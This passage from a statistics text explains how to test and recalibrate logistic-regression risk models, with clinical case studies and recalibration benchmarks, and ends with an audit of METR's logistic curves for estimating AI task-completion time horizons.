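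The test's result also depends on how the groups are chosen. In a 1997 comparison reproduced in Ebrahim's thesis, six statistical packages applied the test to the same data and gave p-values from 0.020 to 0.159, because they placed the boundaries between groups differently. In the cohort of 70,000 patients, Ebrahim found that the test's conclusion changed with the number of groups. Van Calster and colleagues advise against the test for these reasons, and because a p-value does not show what kind of error a model has or how large it is.

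A band around the calibration curve is much more informative in large samples. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues fitted three models of low birth weight to American births from 2017 and tested them on a million others. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test rejected all three, with p-values near zero. But the band for one model, which divided the length of pregnancy into four categories, contained the whole diagonal. At a predicted risk of 5 percent, the band for the true frequency ran from 4.6 to 6.7 percent, which is accurate enough for many purposes. A second model used a linear term for the length of pregnancy, and its band showed errors at very low predicted risks and above 20 percent. The third used a different link function and was miscalibrated at predicted risks below 10 percent.

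If a user can tolerate errors of 2 percentage points and the same band stays within 2 points of the diagonal over the relevant range, the data show that the model is good enough. An ordinary test cannot support that conclusion, because a nonsignificant result, such as one from the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, means only that the test did not detect an error.

### Which tests detect which errors

Two simulation studies from 2026 compared the alternatives. Ebrahim and El-Kotory tested more than twenty methods on samples of 200 to 5,000 cases, with 10,000 simulated datasets per setting. They first fitted correct models to five kinds of predictor data to measure how often each test wrongly rejected a correct model. Then they fitted models that omitted either the square of a predictor or an interaction.

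These omissions varied in size. In the pronounced version of the omitted squared term, the true risk fell from 0.40 at the lowest value of the predictor to 0.05 and then rose to 0.95, while the fitted curve could rise or fall but not do both. In the slight version, the risk started at 0.01, so a rising curve fitted almost perfectly. For the omitted interaction, the risk started at 0.10 in both halves of the population and rose to 0.20 in one half. In the other half, it rose to 0.90 in the pronounced version and 0.30 in the slight version.

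Some tests failed before their power was compared. The classical Pearson and deviance tests, applied to individual cases, sometimes rejected correct models nearly 100 percent of the time because they need many cases with identical predictor values, which continuous predictors do not provide. Spiegelhalter's test, a common check derived from the Brier score, almost never rejected a correct model but also missed real errors. A joint test of slope and intercept had no power, which is inevitable when it is applied to the data used to fit the model.

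Five tests combined acceptable false-alarm rates with high power. McCullagh's test and the Osius-Rojek test standardize the sum of squared residuals so that it has a known distribution even when no two cases share the same predictor values. The le Cessie-van Houwelingen test averages the residuals of cases with similar predictor values. The Stute-Zhu test adds up the residuals in order of the linear predictor and compares the running total with simulated ones. The GiViTI test checks whether a polynomial calibration curve differs from the diagonal. When the model omitted a squared term, the McCullagh, le Cessie-van Houwelingen and GiViTI tests did best. When it omitted a strong interaction, McCullagh's test had more than 70 percent power with 200 cases. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test had a reasonable false-alarm rate but less power than these five, especially when the model was only slightly wrong.

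Ebrahim's study of the grouped test covers more kinds of error, with 158 settings in which the model was wrong and samples of 100 to 50,000 cases. It introduces a test, EDGE, which groups cases by predicted risk, as the Hosmer-Lemeshow test does, but checks only for smooth patterns in the groups' errors. Ebrahim fixed the comparisons in advance, a useful precaution for someone evaluating their own method. After adjustment for false alarms, EDGE's detection rate was on average 6.4 percentage points higher than that of the Hosmer-Lemeshow test.

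Which test did better depended on the type of error. When the model omitted a square, EDGE did at least as well as le Cessie's test in 18 of 21 settings. When it omitted an interaction, le Cessie's test did better in 19 of 27. EDGE groups cases by predicted risk, and the errors from a missing interaction largely cancel within those groups. When the calibration curve crossed the diagonal twice, le Cessie's test detected the problem in 496 of 500 datasets and EDGE in 37. Le Cessie's test was weaker when the link function was wrong, and its published version took 21 minutes on one dataset of 5,000 cases, compared with 14 milliseconds for EDGE.

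| Suspected error | Tests that did well |
|---|---|
| Missing curvature in a predictor | McCullagh, le Cessie, GiViTI, EDGE |
| Missing interaction | McCullagh, Osius-Rojek, le Cessie, Stute-Zhu |
| Wrong link function | Stukel, EDGE, GiViTI for asymmetric links |
| Rapidly oscillating calibration curve | BAGofT, which searches for the most revealing groups |

The two studies share an author and much of their software, so they do not independently confirm each other. Their rankings also did not hold in the real data on 188 births described earlier, where the model omitted two interactions that neither McCullagh's test (p = 0.94) nor le Cessie's (p = 0.72) detected. Ebrahim and El-Kotory therefore recommend using at least two of the better tests together with a calibration curve. An analyst who suspects a particular interaction can more simply add it to the model and test it directly.

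### A published check where only the high risks are wrong

Iron deficiency anemia is sometimes a sign of cancer in the digestive tract, but most patients who undergo invasive examinations for it do not have cancer. The IDIOM model, a logistic regression developed in Dorset, England, predicts the risk of cancer from age, sex and two blood measurements. *Broad external validation of a multivariable risk prediction model for gastrointestinal malignancy* (Almilaji, Webb and colleagues, 2021) checked the model on 1,591 patients from Oxford and Sheffield, 122 of whom had cancer.

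| Patients | Average predicted risk | Event rate | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 8.5% | 7.7% | −0.11 | 0.87 |
| Sheffield | 5.5% | 7.6% | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| Combined | 7.6% | 7.7% | 0.01 | 0.84 |

The combined intercept is almost perfect, and the 95 percent interval for the slope, from 0.60 to 1.07, includes 1. The smoothed calibration curve follows the diagonal up to a predicted risk of about 17 percent and then falls below it. Among patients with a predicted risk of 30 percent, about 20 percent had cancer.

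This error would barely affect an average measure of calibration. About 8 percent of the patients had predicted risks above 17.5 percent. If the model were wrong by 0.10 for all of them and exactly right for everyone else, the integrated calibration index would be only 0.008. The size of the error is also uncertain, because it was estimated from fewer than 130 patients.

Whether the error matters depends on how the predicted risks are used. Almilaji and colleagues note that correcting these patients' risks would leave them all in the highest risk group, which starts at a predicted risk of 8 percent. But a doctor who tells a patient that the chance of cancer is 30 percent is probably overstating it by half.

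The combined figures also don't show that the model slightly overestimated cancer risk in Oxford and clearly underestimated it in Sheffield, because these errors canceled when Almilaji and colleagues merged the data. They merged the data because Sheffield had only 36 cancers, too few for a precise curve. A doctor in Sheffield should still give more weight to the local intercept of 0.35 than to the combined figures, even though it is uncertain.

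The data are most limited for the patients who might be spared an examination. None of those with a predicted risk of at most 1.18 percent had cancer, but there were only about 50 of them, so their true risk could still be as high as 6 percent.

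## How to recalibrate, and what recalibration cannot repair

Recalibration replaces each predicted risk with a function of that risk, estimated from observed outcomes. It leaves the original model unchanged, so the analyst needs only predicted risks and outcomes for some new cases. The methods below are listed roughly by how much they can change the predictions, and therefore by how much data they need. In the formulas, p is the original predicted risk and L is its log-odds.

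| Method | New prediction | Assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept shift | log-odds of a + L | everyone's odds are wrong by the same factor | predictions stay too extreme or too close to the average |
| Logistic recalibration | log-odds of a + b·L | the calibration curve is a straight line on the log-odds scale | curved errors remain |
| Beta calibration | log-odds of a·log(p) − b·log(1 − p) + c, with a and b not negative | one correction suits low risks and another suits high risks | more complicated curves remain |
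| Spline | log-odds of s(L), where s is a smooth curve | event frequency changes smoothly with predicted risk | the curve follows noise where cases are sparse |
| Isotonic regression | the non-decreasing step function closest to the outcomes | the model ranks cases correctly | coarse steps, and risks of exactly 0 or 1 |
| Recalibration within groups | log-odds of a + b·L, with a separate a and b for each group | the error has the same pattern for everyone in a group | small groups have too few events |
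| Refitting | new coefficients for all predictors | the model has the right form | overfitting |

### Intercept shift and logistic recalibration

For an intercept shift, a is the calibration intercept in the new cases. The shift has the same form as the correction for an altered event rate, but its size is estimated from outcomes instead of known sampling rates.

An intercept shift works well in the coin-flip example, where a model without Z predicts 0.30 and 0.70 and Z = 1 becomes more common. The true risks given X are then 0.42 and 0.82. The best shift, 0.58, changes the predictions to about 0.43 and 0.81. With unlimited data, logistic recalibration would reproduce the true risks exactly, using an intercept of 0.60 and a slope of 1.09. But estimating the slope adds random error, which in this example outweighs the gain unless there are more than about 1,000 new cases. Either correction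 is right only for the new share of people with Z = 1, so the analyst has to repeat it if that share changes again.

Mishra and colleagues trace logistic recalibration to Cox's 1958 proposal. In machine learning it is usually called Platt scaling, after a method Platt published in 1999 for turning the scores of support vector machines into probabilities. The two methods are the same only if Platt scaling uses the log-odds of the predicted risk. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of recalibration methods, also includes tests of scikit-learn's version applied to the predicted risk itself. Used this way, Platt scaling can make correct predictions worse. Suppose three groups of equal size have true risks of 0.01, 0.10 and 0.50, and the model predicts exactly these. Even with unlimited data, Platt scaling on the predicted risks changes them to about 0.04, 0.07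 and 0.51.

This happens because no choice of coefficients in that version leaves every prediction unchanged. *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (Vennos, Xing and Franck, 2026) argues that a recalibration method should be able to leave them unchanged. Logistic recalibration on the log-odds can, with a = 0 and b = 1. The paper therefore first tests whether recalibration is needed, by comparing the likelihood of the outcomes under the original predictions with the likelihood under the best recalibrated ones. For yes-or-no outcomes, twice the difference in log-likelihood approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom if the model is calibrated. The test can detect only errors that logistic recalibration could correct.

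### Curved corrections

In the population the three-group model was fitted to, the calibration slope is 1 and the intercept is 0, so neither of the simpler methods changes the fitted values. The more flexible methods do change them, as these results with unlimited data show.

| Method | No risk factors | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept shift or logistic recalibration | 0.041 | 0.217 | 0.641 |
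| Beta calibration | 0.072 | 0.135 | 0.693 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| True risk | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Beta calibration adjusts the two ends of the probability scale separately. The coefficient a determines how the new log-odds vary with p near 0, where log(1 − p) hardly changes, and b determines this near 1. If a equals b, the formula reduces to logistic recalibration. In the example, beta calibration removes most of the error, but it cannot give the first two groups the same risk because its curve has to rise between them.

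Quadratic scaling, which adds a multiple of L² to logistic recalibration, would recover all three risks. Its curve would fall until a predicted risk of about 0.10 and then rise, so it would reverse the order of some cases if a later population contained predicted risks below that point. Mishra and colleagues would consider the result a fundamentally different model rather than a recalibration, because it changes the ranking. A spline can also reverse the order. Analysts usually guard against this by using few knots or penalizing the curve's bending.

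Isotonic regression cannot reverse the order of the predicted risks, and it recovers the true risks here because they never fall as the predicted risk rises. Its steps are a problem in small samples, because the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm gives a risk of exactly 0 to every case ranked below the first event in the recalibration data. If one new case in that range has the event, the log loss is infinite, as *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) reports for some of its tests.

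Venn-Abers calibration makes these estimates less extreme. For each new case, it fits isotonic regression twice, once with the case added as a non-event and once as an event. It then combines the case's two fitted probabilities, p₀ and p₁, into p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁). If 20 people share the lowest predicted risk and none had the event, isotonic regression gives a new person with that prediction a risk of 0. Venn-Abers calibration gives 1/22, or about 0.045, because p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 1/21.

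If only one decision threshold matters, a simpler curve may be enough. Mishra and colleagues propose a weighted logistic recalibration that gives cases less weight the further their event frequency is from the threshold. With a threshold of 0.15 and one of the weightings they illustrate, the three-group predictions become about 0.078, 0.145 and 0.25. Doctors would then treat only the highest group. This is the right decision for all three groups and raises the net benefit from 0.196 to the maximum of 0.216. However, the middle group is only just below the threshold, and people with a true risk of 0.70 have a predicted risk of 0.25, so these predictions are unsuitable for telling patients their risk.

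### Recalibration within groups, and refitting

Recalibration within groups uses the group as extra information, so it can assign different risks to people with the same prediction, which a single function cannot do. If users of the model without Z begin to record Z, logistic recalibration within each Z group turns the two predictions of 0.30 and 0.70 into all four true risks. This is close to multicalibration, but for a few groups that do not overlap.

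Recalibrating within groups is difficult when the groups are small. Xu, Maity and Dubin (2025), in *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning*, studied 50,380 intensive care patients in 17 diagnosis groups, with death rates from 1.7 to 22 percent. One group had only 31 deaths. They first fitted a model to all patients, then adjusted its coefficients for each group with a penalty and recalibrated within the group. The resulting models were generally better calibrated than the model for all patients. Because they also changed the coefficients, we cannot attribute the improvement to recalibration alone.

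Refitting re-estimates every coefficient, so it can also improve the ranking. In *Real world deployment of a pancreatic cancer risk model*, refitting a model based on decision trees to data from 2018 and 2019 raised its c statistic in 2020 from 0.69 to 0.81 among patients with complete data, although only 49 of them had cancer. But refitting does not correct a wrong functional form. With a single predictor, refitting a logistic regression and logistically recalibrating it give the same fitted values. So in the population where 80 percent of people have one risk factor, logistic recalibration gives the same risks as refitting did earlier. The lowest group's fitted risk becomes 0.012, which is further from the true 0.10 than the original 0.041.

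### Why the result needs separate data

Recalibration needs data that the original model was not fitted to, because logistic recalibration on the original data would change nothing, however badly the model is overfitted. The new data cannot also be used to judge how well recalibration worked. A logistically recalibrated model has a calibration slope of exactly 1 and an intercept of exactly 0 in the data used to recalibrate it, for the same reason that a logistic regression does in the data it was fitted to.

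*External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* probably shows this effect. For one of its models, which predict lung inflammation after radiotherapy, an intercept shift improved the calibration intercept from 1.805 to −0.045, and updating the slope as well gave an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Values this exact suggest that the researchers checked the updated model on the same patients they had used to update it. If so, any model updated this way would have had the same values, and they don't measure calibration in new patients.

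Recalibration can make predictions worse while appearing to improve them, if it is checked on the same cases used to estimate it. Even if the predictions were already perfect, each estimated coefficient lowers the log loss by about 1/(2n) in the n cases used and raises it by about as much in other cases. Logistic recalibration estimates two coefficients, so with 100 cases it would appear to improve a perfect model by about 0.01 but would make it worse by about 0.01. The analyst can instead recalibrate on one half of the new data and check on the other, or cross-validate the recalibration and then estimate the final version from all the new data.

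### Experiments comparing the methods

*Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (Ma, Jia and Zhang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for logistic regression. Ma and colleagues fitted a ridge logistic regression to a 2015 survey of American high school students to predict whether a student reported a suicide attempt in the past year, and applied it to four later surveys. The calibration slope stayed between 0.99 and 1.01, but in three of the surveys the predicted risks were too high on average. They then updated the model with between 250 and 4,000 students from each survey, checked it on other students, and repeated this 50 times. They called calibration close if the intercept was within 0.10 of 0 and the slope within 0.10 of 1. The table shows how often each method achieved this with 1,000 students, about 100 of whom had reported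 an attempt.

| Survey | Calibration intercept before updating | Intercept shift | Logistic recalibration | Refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | −0.27 | 88% | 84% | 22% |
| 2019 | −0.12 | 80% | 76% | 54% |
| 2021 | 0.03 | 84% | 72% | 68% |
| 2023 | −0.15 | 76% | 66% | 70% |

The intercept shift did best every time, as expected when the slope needs no correction. In 2021 the original model already met the criterion, and even the smallest update made it fail in 16 percent of repetitions. With 250 students, refitting lowered the c statistic by about 0.04, and the intercept shift had a better Brier score in all 50 repetitions for every survey. With 2,000 students and about 200 attempts, the intercept shift achieved close calibration in 92 to 100 percent of repetitions.

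*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* also reports that small recalibration samples do harm, based on a simulation with known true risks. For models fitted to 500 patients, every kind of recalibration on 100 new patients made calibration worse. In one setting with a 10 percent event rate, logistic recalibration increased the average distance between predicted risks and true event frequencies from 0.015 to 0.035 for TabPFN-3.5, a neural network pretrained on simulated tables. Logistic recalibration on 500 new patients reduced this error from 0.019 to 0.008 for a penalized logistic regression fitted to just 200 patients with a 3 percent event rate. Isotonic regression gave the worst results with both 100 and 500 new patients. The new patients came from the population the models were fitted to, so there was often little to correct. On real data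 where the event rate had changed, recalibration on 500 local patients removed most of the error.

Two large benchmarks cover many other kinds of model. Berta and colleagues compared recalibration methods, along with the unchanged predictions, by how often each had a better Brier score than the others. In 832 experiments with standard models, including logistic regression, the best methods won about 60 percent of comparisons and the unchanged predictions about 50 percent. Beta calibration, quadratic scaling and a penalized spline won more than 70 percent for newer models on tabular data. Logistic recalibration on the log-odds did best for image classifiers, winning over 80 percent. Methods that produce step functions did worse than smooth ones, and a variant of isotonic regression that joins the steps with sloping lines did better than the standard version.

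Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested 21 kinds of classifier and measured the average change in each score.

| Method | Average change in log loss | How often log loss improved | Average change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venn-Abers | −14.2% | 63% | −4.1% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67% | −3.9% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 50% | not given here |
| Isotonic regression | slightly worse | not given here | −3.7% |

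Isotonic regression improved the Brier score but not log loss, probably because some of its predicted risks were exactly 0 or 1. The effect of recalibration also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Recalibration generally helped linear discriminant analysis, a close relative of logistic regression, and harmed CatBoost, a strong model based on decision trees. Part of the harm may come from the study design, since holding out cases for recalibration left fewer for fitting the model.

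These results support using simple methods to recalibrate a logistic regression. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* found that quadratic scaling, which fits a curved correction, did about as well as the simpler logistic methods with few recalibration cases and better with more, so it is worth trying when there are many cases.

### What no function of the fitted value can repair

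Two people with the same predicted risk before recalibration also have the same predicted risk after it. In the U-shaped example, the model predicts 0.367 for all three groups, whose true risks are 0.50, 0.10 and 0.50, and no recalibration, however flexible, can improve on that prediction.

In the related example with true risks of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.60, the fitted values of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45 distinguish the groups but rank the first two in the wrong order. Isotonic regression therefore pools those two groups and predicts 0.30, 0.30 and 0.60. These predictions are moderately calibrated, yet doctors with a treatment threshold of 0.40 would leave the first group untreated, although half of its members have the event. A curve that falls and then rises could recover all three risks, but only by reversing the model's ranking of the first two groups.

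Berta and colleagues describe the general limit using the Brier score or log loss. Recalibration can reduce the part of the loss caused by miscalibration, but not the part caused by the model's failure to separate cases with different risks. It can increase the second part if it gives different predicted risks the same new value.

A calibration curve can look excellent while errors of this kind remain. Ebrahim, El-Kotory and Hussein (2026), in *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough*, fitted a logistic regression for death in hospital to patients with acute illnesses and applied it to 4,130 patients with chronic ones. The model predicted 40 percent mortality, but 10.4 percent died. They recalibrated it on half of the chronic patients and tested it on the other half. After every kind of recalibration the calibration curve was close to the diagonal, but a test that uses the predictors still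 found errors that differed among patients with the same predicted risk (p = 0.001 after the intercept shift). An error in estimating the recalibration could not have caused this, because it would affect all patients with the same predicted risk equally.

### Recalibrating a deployed model

The Mount Sinai hospitals in New York use a model called MUST-Plus to decide which patients a dietitian should assess for malnutrition. The model is a random forest, an average of many decision trees, but recalibration works the same way as for a logistic regression. Liou, Scott and colleagues recalibrated MUST-Plus on about 49,600 patients from 2021 and 2022 and tested the result on 17,278 patients from 2023 (*Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, 2024).

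The model ranked patients fairly well, with a c statistic of 0.81, but its predicted risks differed from the calibration curve by 0.19 on average. An intercept shift reduced this difference to 0.04 and logistic recalibration reduced it to 0.01, so most of the improvement came from the shift. Calibration also improved in the subgroups.

| Patients | Intercept before | Slope before | Intercept after logistic recalibration | Slope after |
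|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −1.07 | 1.43 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| White | −1.17 | 1.29 | −0.15 | 0.82 |
| Male | −0.88 | 1.40 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Female | −1.49 | 1.42 | −0.11 | 0.91 |

Liou and colleagues seem to have estimated each intercept together with the slope, because the overall intercept was still 0.36 after the intercept shift instead of close to 0. They probably also shifted men and women separately, because a common shift would have left the two groups' intercepts about 0.6 apart, and they were almost equal. Small differences between groups remained after logistic recalibration, and the slopes below 1 mean the new predictions were slightly too extreme.

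Recalibration improved the model's calibration, but at the existing threshold it reduced the share of malnourished patients the model identified from 75 to 35 percent, and to 27 percent among women. The share of other patients it correctly left out rose from 74 to 93 percent. Both changes occurred because recalibration lowered predicted risks that had been too high, so fewer patients exceeded the threshold. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated an ovarian cancer model, it instead identified more cancers and raised more false alarms. Logistic recalibration doesn't change how patients rank by predicted risk, so a hospital using the malnutrition model could select the same patients as before by lowering the threshold. A hospital should choose the threshold again whenever it recalibrates, because staff may have chosen the old one to suit the inaccurate risks.

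### Whether to recalibrate or rebuild

Ebrahim and colleagues propose correcting each kind of error with the smallest update that removes it. The table adapts their rule. If several rows apply, the lowest one determines the update.

| Error in new cases | Update |
|---|---|
| none large enough to affect decisions | keep the model |
| average risk too high or too low | intercept shift |
| risks too extreme or too close to the average | logistic recalibration |
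| curved calibration curve | beta calibration, a spline or isotonic regression |
| different errors among people with the same predicted risk | rebuild, or recalibrate within groups if a known grouping explains the errors |

To look for the last kind of error, the analyst can fit a logistic regression to the new outcomes with a spline in L, then add the predictors, their squares and their products. If these additions improve predictions on further cases, people with the same predicted risk have different event rates. Ebrahim and colleagues use formal tests based on the same idea. In their simulations with 1,000 new cases, these tests detected a missing interaction, threshold effect or U-shaped effect in 96 to 100 percent of datasets, while the Hosmer-Lemeshow test did so in 46 to 58 percent. Across all the kinds of error they simulated, their procedure chose the right update about 83 percent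 of the time.

Rebuilding a model needs far more data than recalibrating it, and it can also fail. Using data on 1,000 burn patients from 40 facilities, 150 of whom died, Ebrahim and colleagues added splines and an interaction until the tests found no more errors in the fitting data. They then split the facilities in half at random 20 times, each time refitting the revised model on one half and testing it on the other. The tests still found errors among patients with the same predicted risk in 75 percent of the splits, compared with 70 percent for the original model. Much of this was probably estimation error, because each fit had only about 75 deaths. In simulations where the revised form was exactly right, the tests still found such errors in 45 percent of splits.

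The number of new events therefore limits the choice. With a few dozen events, an analyst should usually do no more than shift the intercept, and only if the average predicted risk is clearly wrong. With 100 to 200, logistic recalibration becomes reasonable if the calibration slope is clearly different from 1. Curved corrections and rebuilding generally need several hundred events or more. These numbers are rough guides, since a large error is worth correcting with less data than a small one. If the model needs rebuilding but events are scarce, the analyst can shift the intercept for now, warn users that the risks are right only on average, and collect the outcomes and missing predictors that a new model would need.

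## A worked audit: METR's logistic curves for AI task success

METR, a nonprofit research group, uses logistic regression to express an AI system's ability in human working time. Its researchers give the system tasks, mostly in software engineering, and fit its success rate against the time a skilled person needs for each task. The best-known result is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the fitted value is 0.50. These horizons can be taken as the task lengths at which the system succeeds at the stated rate only if the fitted values can be read as probabilities of success.

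### Two coefficients and the 80% horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The 2026 version has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, and the longest take a person up to 30 hours. Each AI system attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. If t is the human time, the model is

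log(p/(1 − p)) = β·(log h − log t)

METR estimates h and β separately for each AI system. The fitted value is 0.50 when t equals h, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are (h/t)^β, so with a slope of 0.6, halving a task's length multiplies the odds by about 1.5. At a fitted value of 0.80 the odds are 4, which gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

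The slope therefore strongly affects every horizon except the 50% one. The table shows two AI systems that both have a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Horizon | Slope 0.6 | Slope 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 121 hours | 68 hours |
| 80% | 71 minutes | 127 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 2.3 minutes |

The first column is close to METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that had the longest 50% horizon in March 2026. Its horizons of about 12 hours and 70 minutes imply a slope of 0.59. (Some papers use logarithms to base 2, which turns a slope of 0.6 into 0.42.)

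The curve has only two coefficients, so it cannot change at one end without changing at the other. Suppose an AI system succeeds at 90 percent of 10-minute tasks, 50 percent of 100-minute tasks and 10 percent of 1,000-minute tasks. A logistic curve fits these rates exactly, with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes and an 80% horizon of 23 minutes. If a new version succeeds at 30 percent of the 1,000-minute tasks and the other rates stay the same, the fitted 50% horizon rises to 178 minutes, but the 80% horizon falls to 19 minutes, even though the new version is no worse at any of the three task lengths.

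Thomas Kwa, who helped develop the method, acknowledges this problem in the January 2026 note *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* and says a monotone spline would be better. Kwa gives four reasons why METR kept two parameters. The 80% horizon began as an afterthought, METR wanted a method that people could easily understand, and the suite had too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters. Computing time also mattered, because reproducing the results takes about 300,000 logistic fits, mostly for confidence intervals.

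METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The balance property therefore holds for the weighted totals. A perfect calibration slope and intercept under these weights are again no evidence that the curve has the right shape.

### Failures on very easy tasks

The statistician Alexander Barry (2026) tested the logistic shape in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a research note for METR. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail them. Log loss penalizes confident errors heavily, so these failures make the whole curve shallower, as one wrong guess did in Wichmann and Hill's example.

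To measure the effect, Barry changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task that takes people less than 15 minutes. Although this improved its record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, so its failures on short tasks had added three hours to the original estimate. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. These figures imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9.

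Until March 3, 2026, a mistake in METR's code had a similar effect. The code subtracted a penalty of β² from the log-likelihood, which made every curve slightly too shallow. The penalty applied only to the slope, so the fitted curves still predicted the correct weighted number of successes and pivoted around the middle of the tasks. This moved the 50 percent crossing to longer tasks for strong AI systems, whose curves fall to 50 percent only among the longest tasks, and to shorter tasks for weak ones. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20 percent and generally raised 80% horizons.

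### Other curves for the same data

Barry also fitted several alternatives. One keeps the logistic form but gives all AI systems the same slope. Another multiplies the fitted success rate by 0.995, so even the easiest task has some chance of failure. Others replace the logistic curve with one that approaches 0 and 1 more slowly, minimize squared error instead of log loss, or use loess, isotonic regression or a spline. For Claude Opus 4.6, the system most sensitive to the choice of method, the 50% horizons from reasonable methods differ by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of about 2. Most alternatives give a shorter 50% horizon than METR's curve, and many give a longer 80% horizon.

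To compare the curves, Barry left out one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the outcomes for the omitted family. The logistic curve with a shared slope had the lowest squared error and log loss. Estimating a separate slope for each system apparently adds more noise than information. Loess and most of the other logistic versions did about as well as METR's curve, so the data do not clearly favor curves with more flexible shapes.

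### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a bend that Barry's separate fits had not established. They reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems. Their simpler model is

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·f(log t)

Here α measures each system's ability, while the slope β and the curve f are the same for all systems. f is a spline that never decreases, so in the model longer tasks are never easier. Barry had fitted a separate spline to each system. Using one shared spline means its shape is estimated from 26 sets of results, which largely answers Kwa's concern that there are too few tasks to estimate extra parameters.

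The fitted f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. On average, a 20-minute task in the suite is hardly more difficult for AI systems than a 3-minute one. METR's line keeps the same slope through this range, so it tends to predict too much success on the shorter tasks there and too little on the longer ones. The flatness also makes a horizon in this range hard to interpret. If a system succeeds at 52 percent of 2-minute tasks and 48 percent of 30-minute tasks, a small overall improvement could move its 50% horizon from somewhere between those lengths to beyond 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

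They compared the curves on task families left out of the fit, using log loss, the Brier score and two scores that test particular horizons. These last two are elementary scores. For a threshold q, an attempt costs q if it fails although its fitted value was above q, and 1 − q if it succeeds although its fitted value was below q. The average cost is closely related to net benefit:

elementary score = (1 − q) × (event rate − net benefit)

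In the three-group example with a threshold of 15 percent, the elementary score is 0.088 for the misspecified model and 0.072 for the true risks, where lower is better. A Murphy diagram plots the elementary score against the threshold q. If one model has the lower score at every q, it is at least as good on every proper scoring rule, because all these rules are weighted averages of elementary scores. The Brier score, for example, is twice the area under the curve.

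The elementary score is well suited to time horizons. A fitted value is above 0.80 exactly when the task is shorter than the 80% horizon, so that horizon is the only feature of the curve that affects the score at q = 0.80. Because the score at a single threshold is noisy, Nguyen and Fithian averaged it over thresholds within 0.05 of 0.50 and of 0.80.

The four scores, each computed with three ways of weighting the tasks, give 12 comparisons. The spline model had a better point estimate than the shared-slope logistic curve in all 12, and so did a more elaborate model that also estimates each task's difficulty. The shared-slope curve beat METR's original version in 11 of 12. The comparisons are not independent, because they all use the same attempts. The improvement comes mainly from systems from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their new horizons fall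 outside METR's 95% intervals. The curves almost coincide for the strongest systems, so the flat stretch is little evidence against their 50% horizons.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

METR's predictor leaves out everything that makes one two-hour task harder for an AI system than another. This variation can be detected because METR runs each task several times, whereas one run per task would not be enough.

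METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an agent based on GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin flip, six attempts would all have had the same result for only 3 percent of tasks.

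The pattern holds across the whole suite. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the fitted values were right for every task and attempts were independent, a system's attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60 percent of system-task pairs, but this happens in 83 percent. The independence assumption in METR's likelihood is therefore clearly wrong, although this alone does not make the fitted averages wrong.

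Repeated attempts at the same task provide less evidence than attempts at different tasks. If the GPT-5 agent's chance of success is 0 for a third of tasks, 1 for a third and near 0.50 for the rest, two attempts at the same task have a correlation of about two-thirds. Six attempts at one task then provide about as much information about the average success rate as single attempts at 1.4 different tasks. METR's confidence intervals allow for this, because its bootstrap resamples families first, then tasks, then attempts. But Nguyen and Fithian plot observed success rates with error bars that treat all attempts as independent. With a correlation of two-thirds and six attempts per task, those bars should be about twice as wide, so some gaps between the curve and the data may be due to chance.

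### Typical and marginal 80% horizons

METR's logistic curves omit differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, which led to a dispute over what its 80% horizon measures. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a model that includes these differences. In that model, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI systems as an average task about 4.7 times as long.

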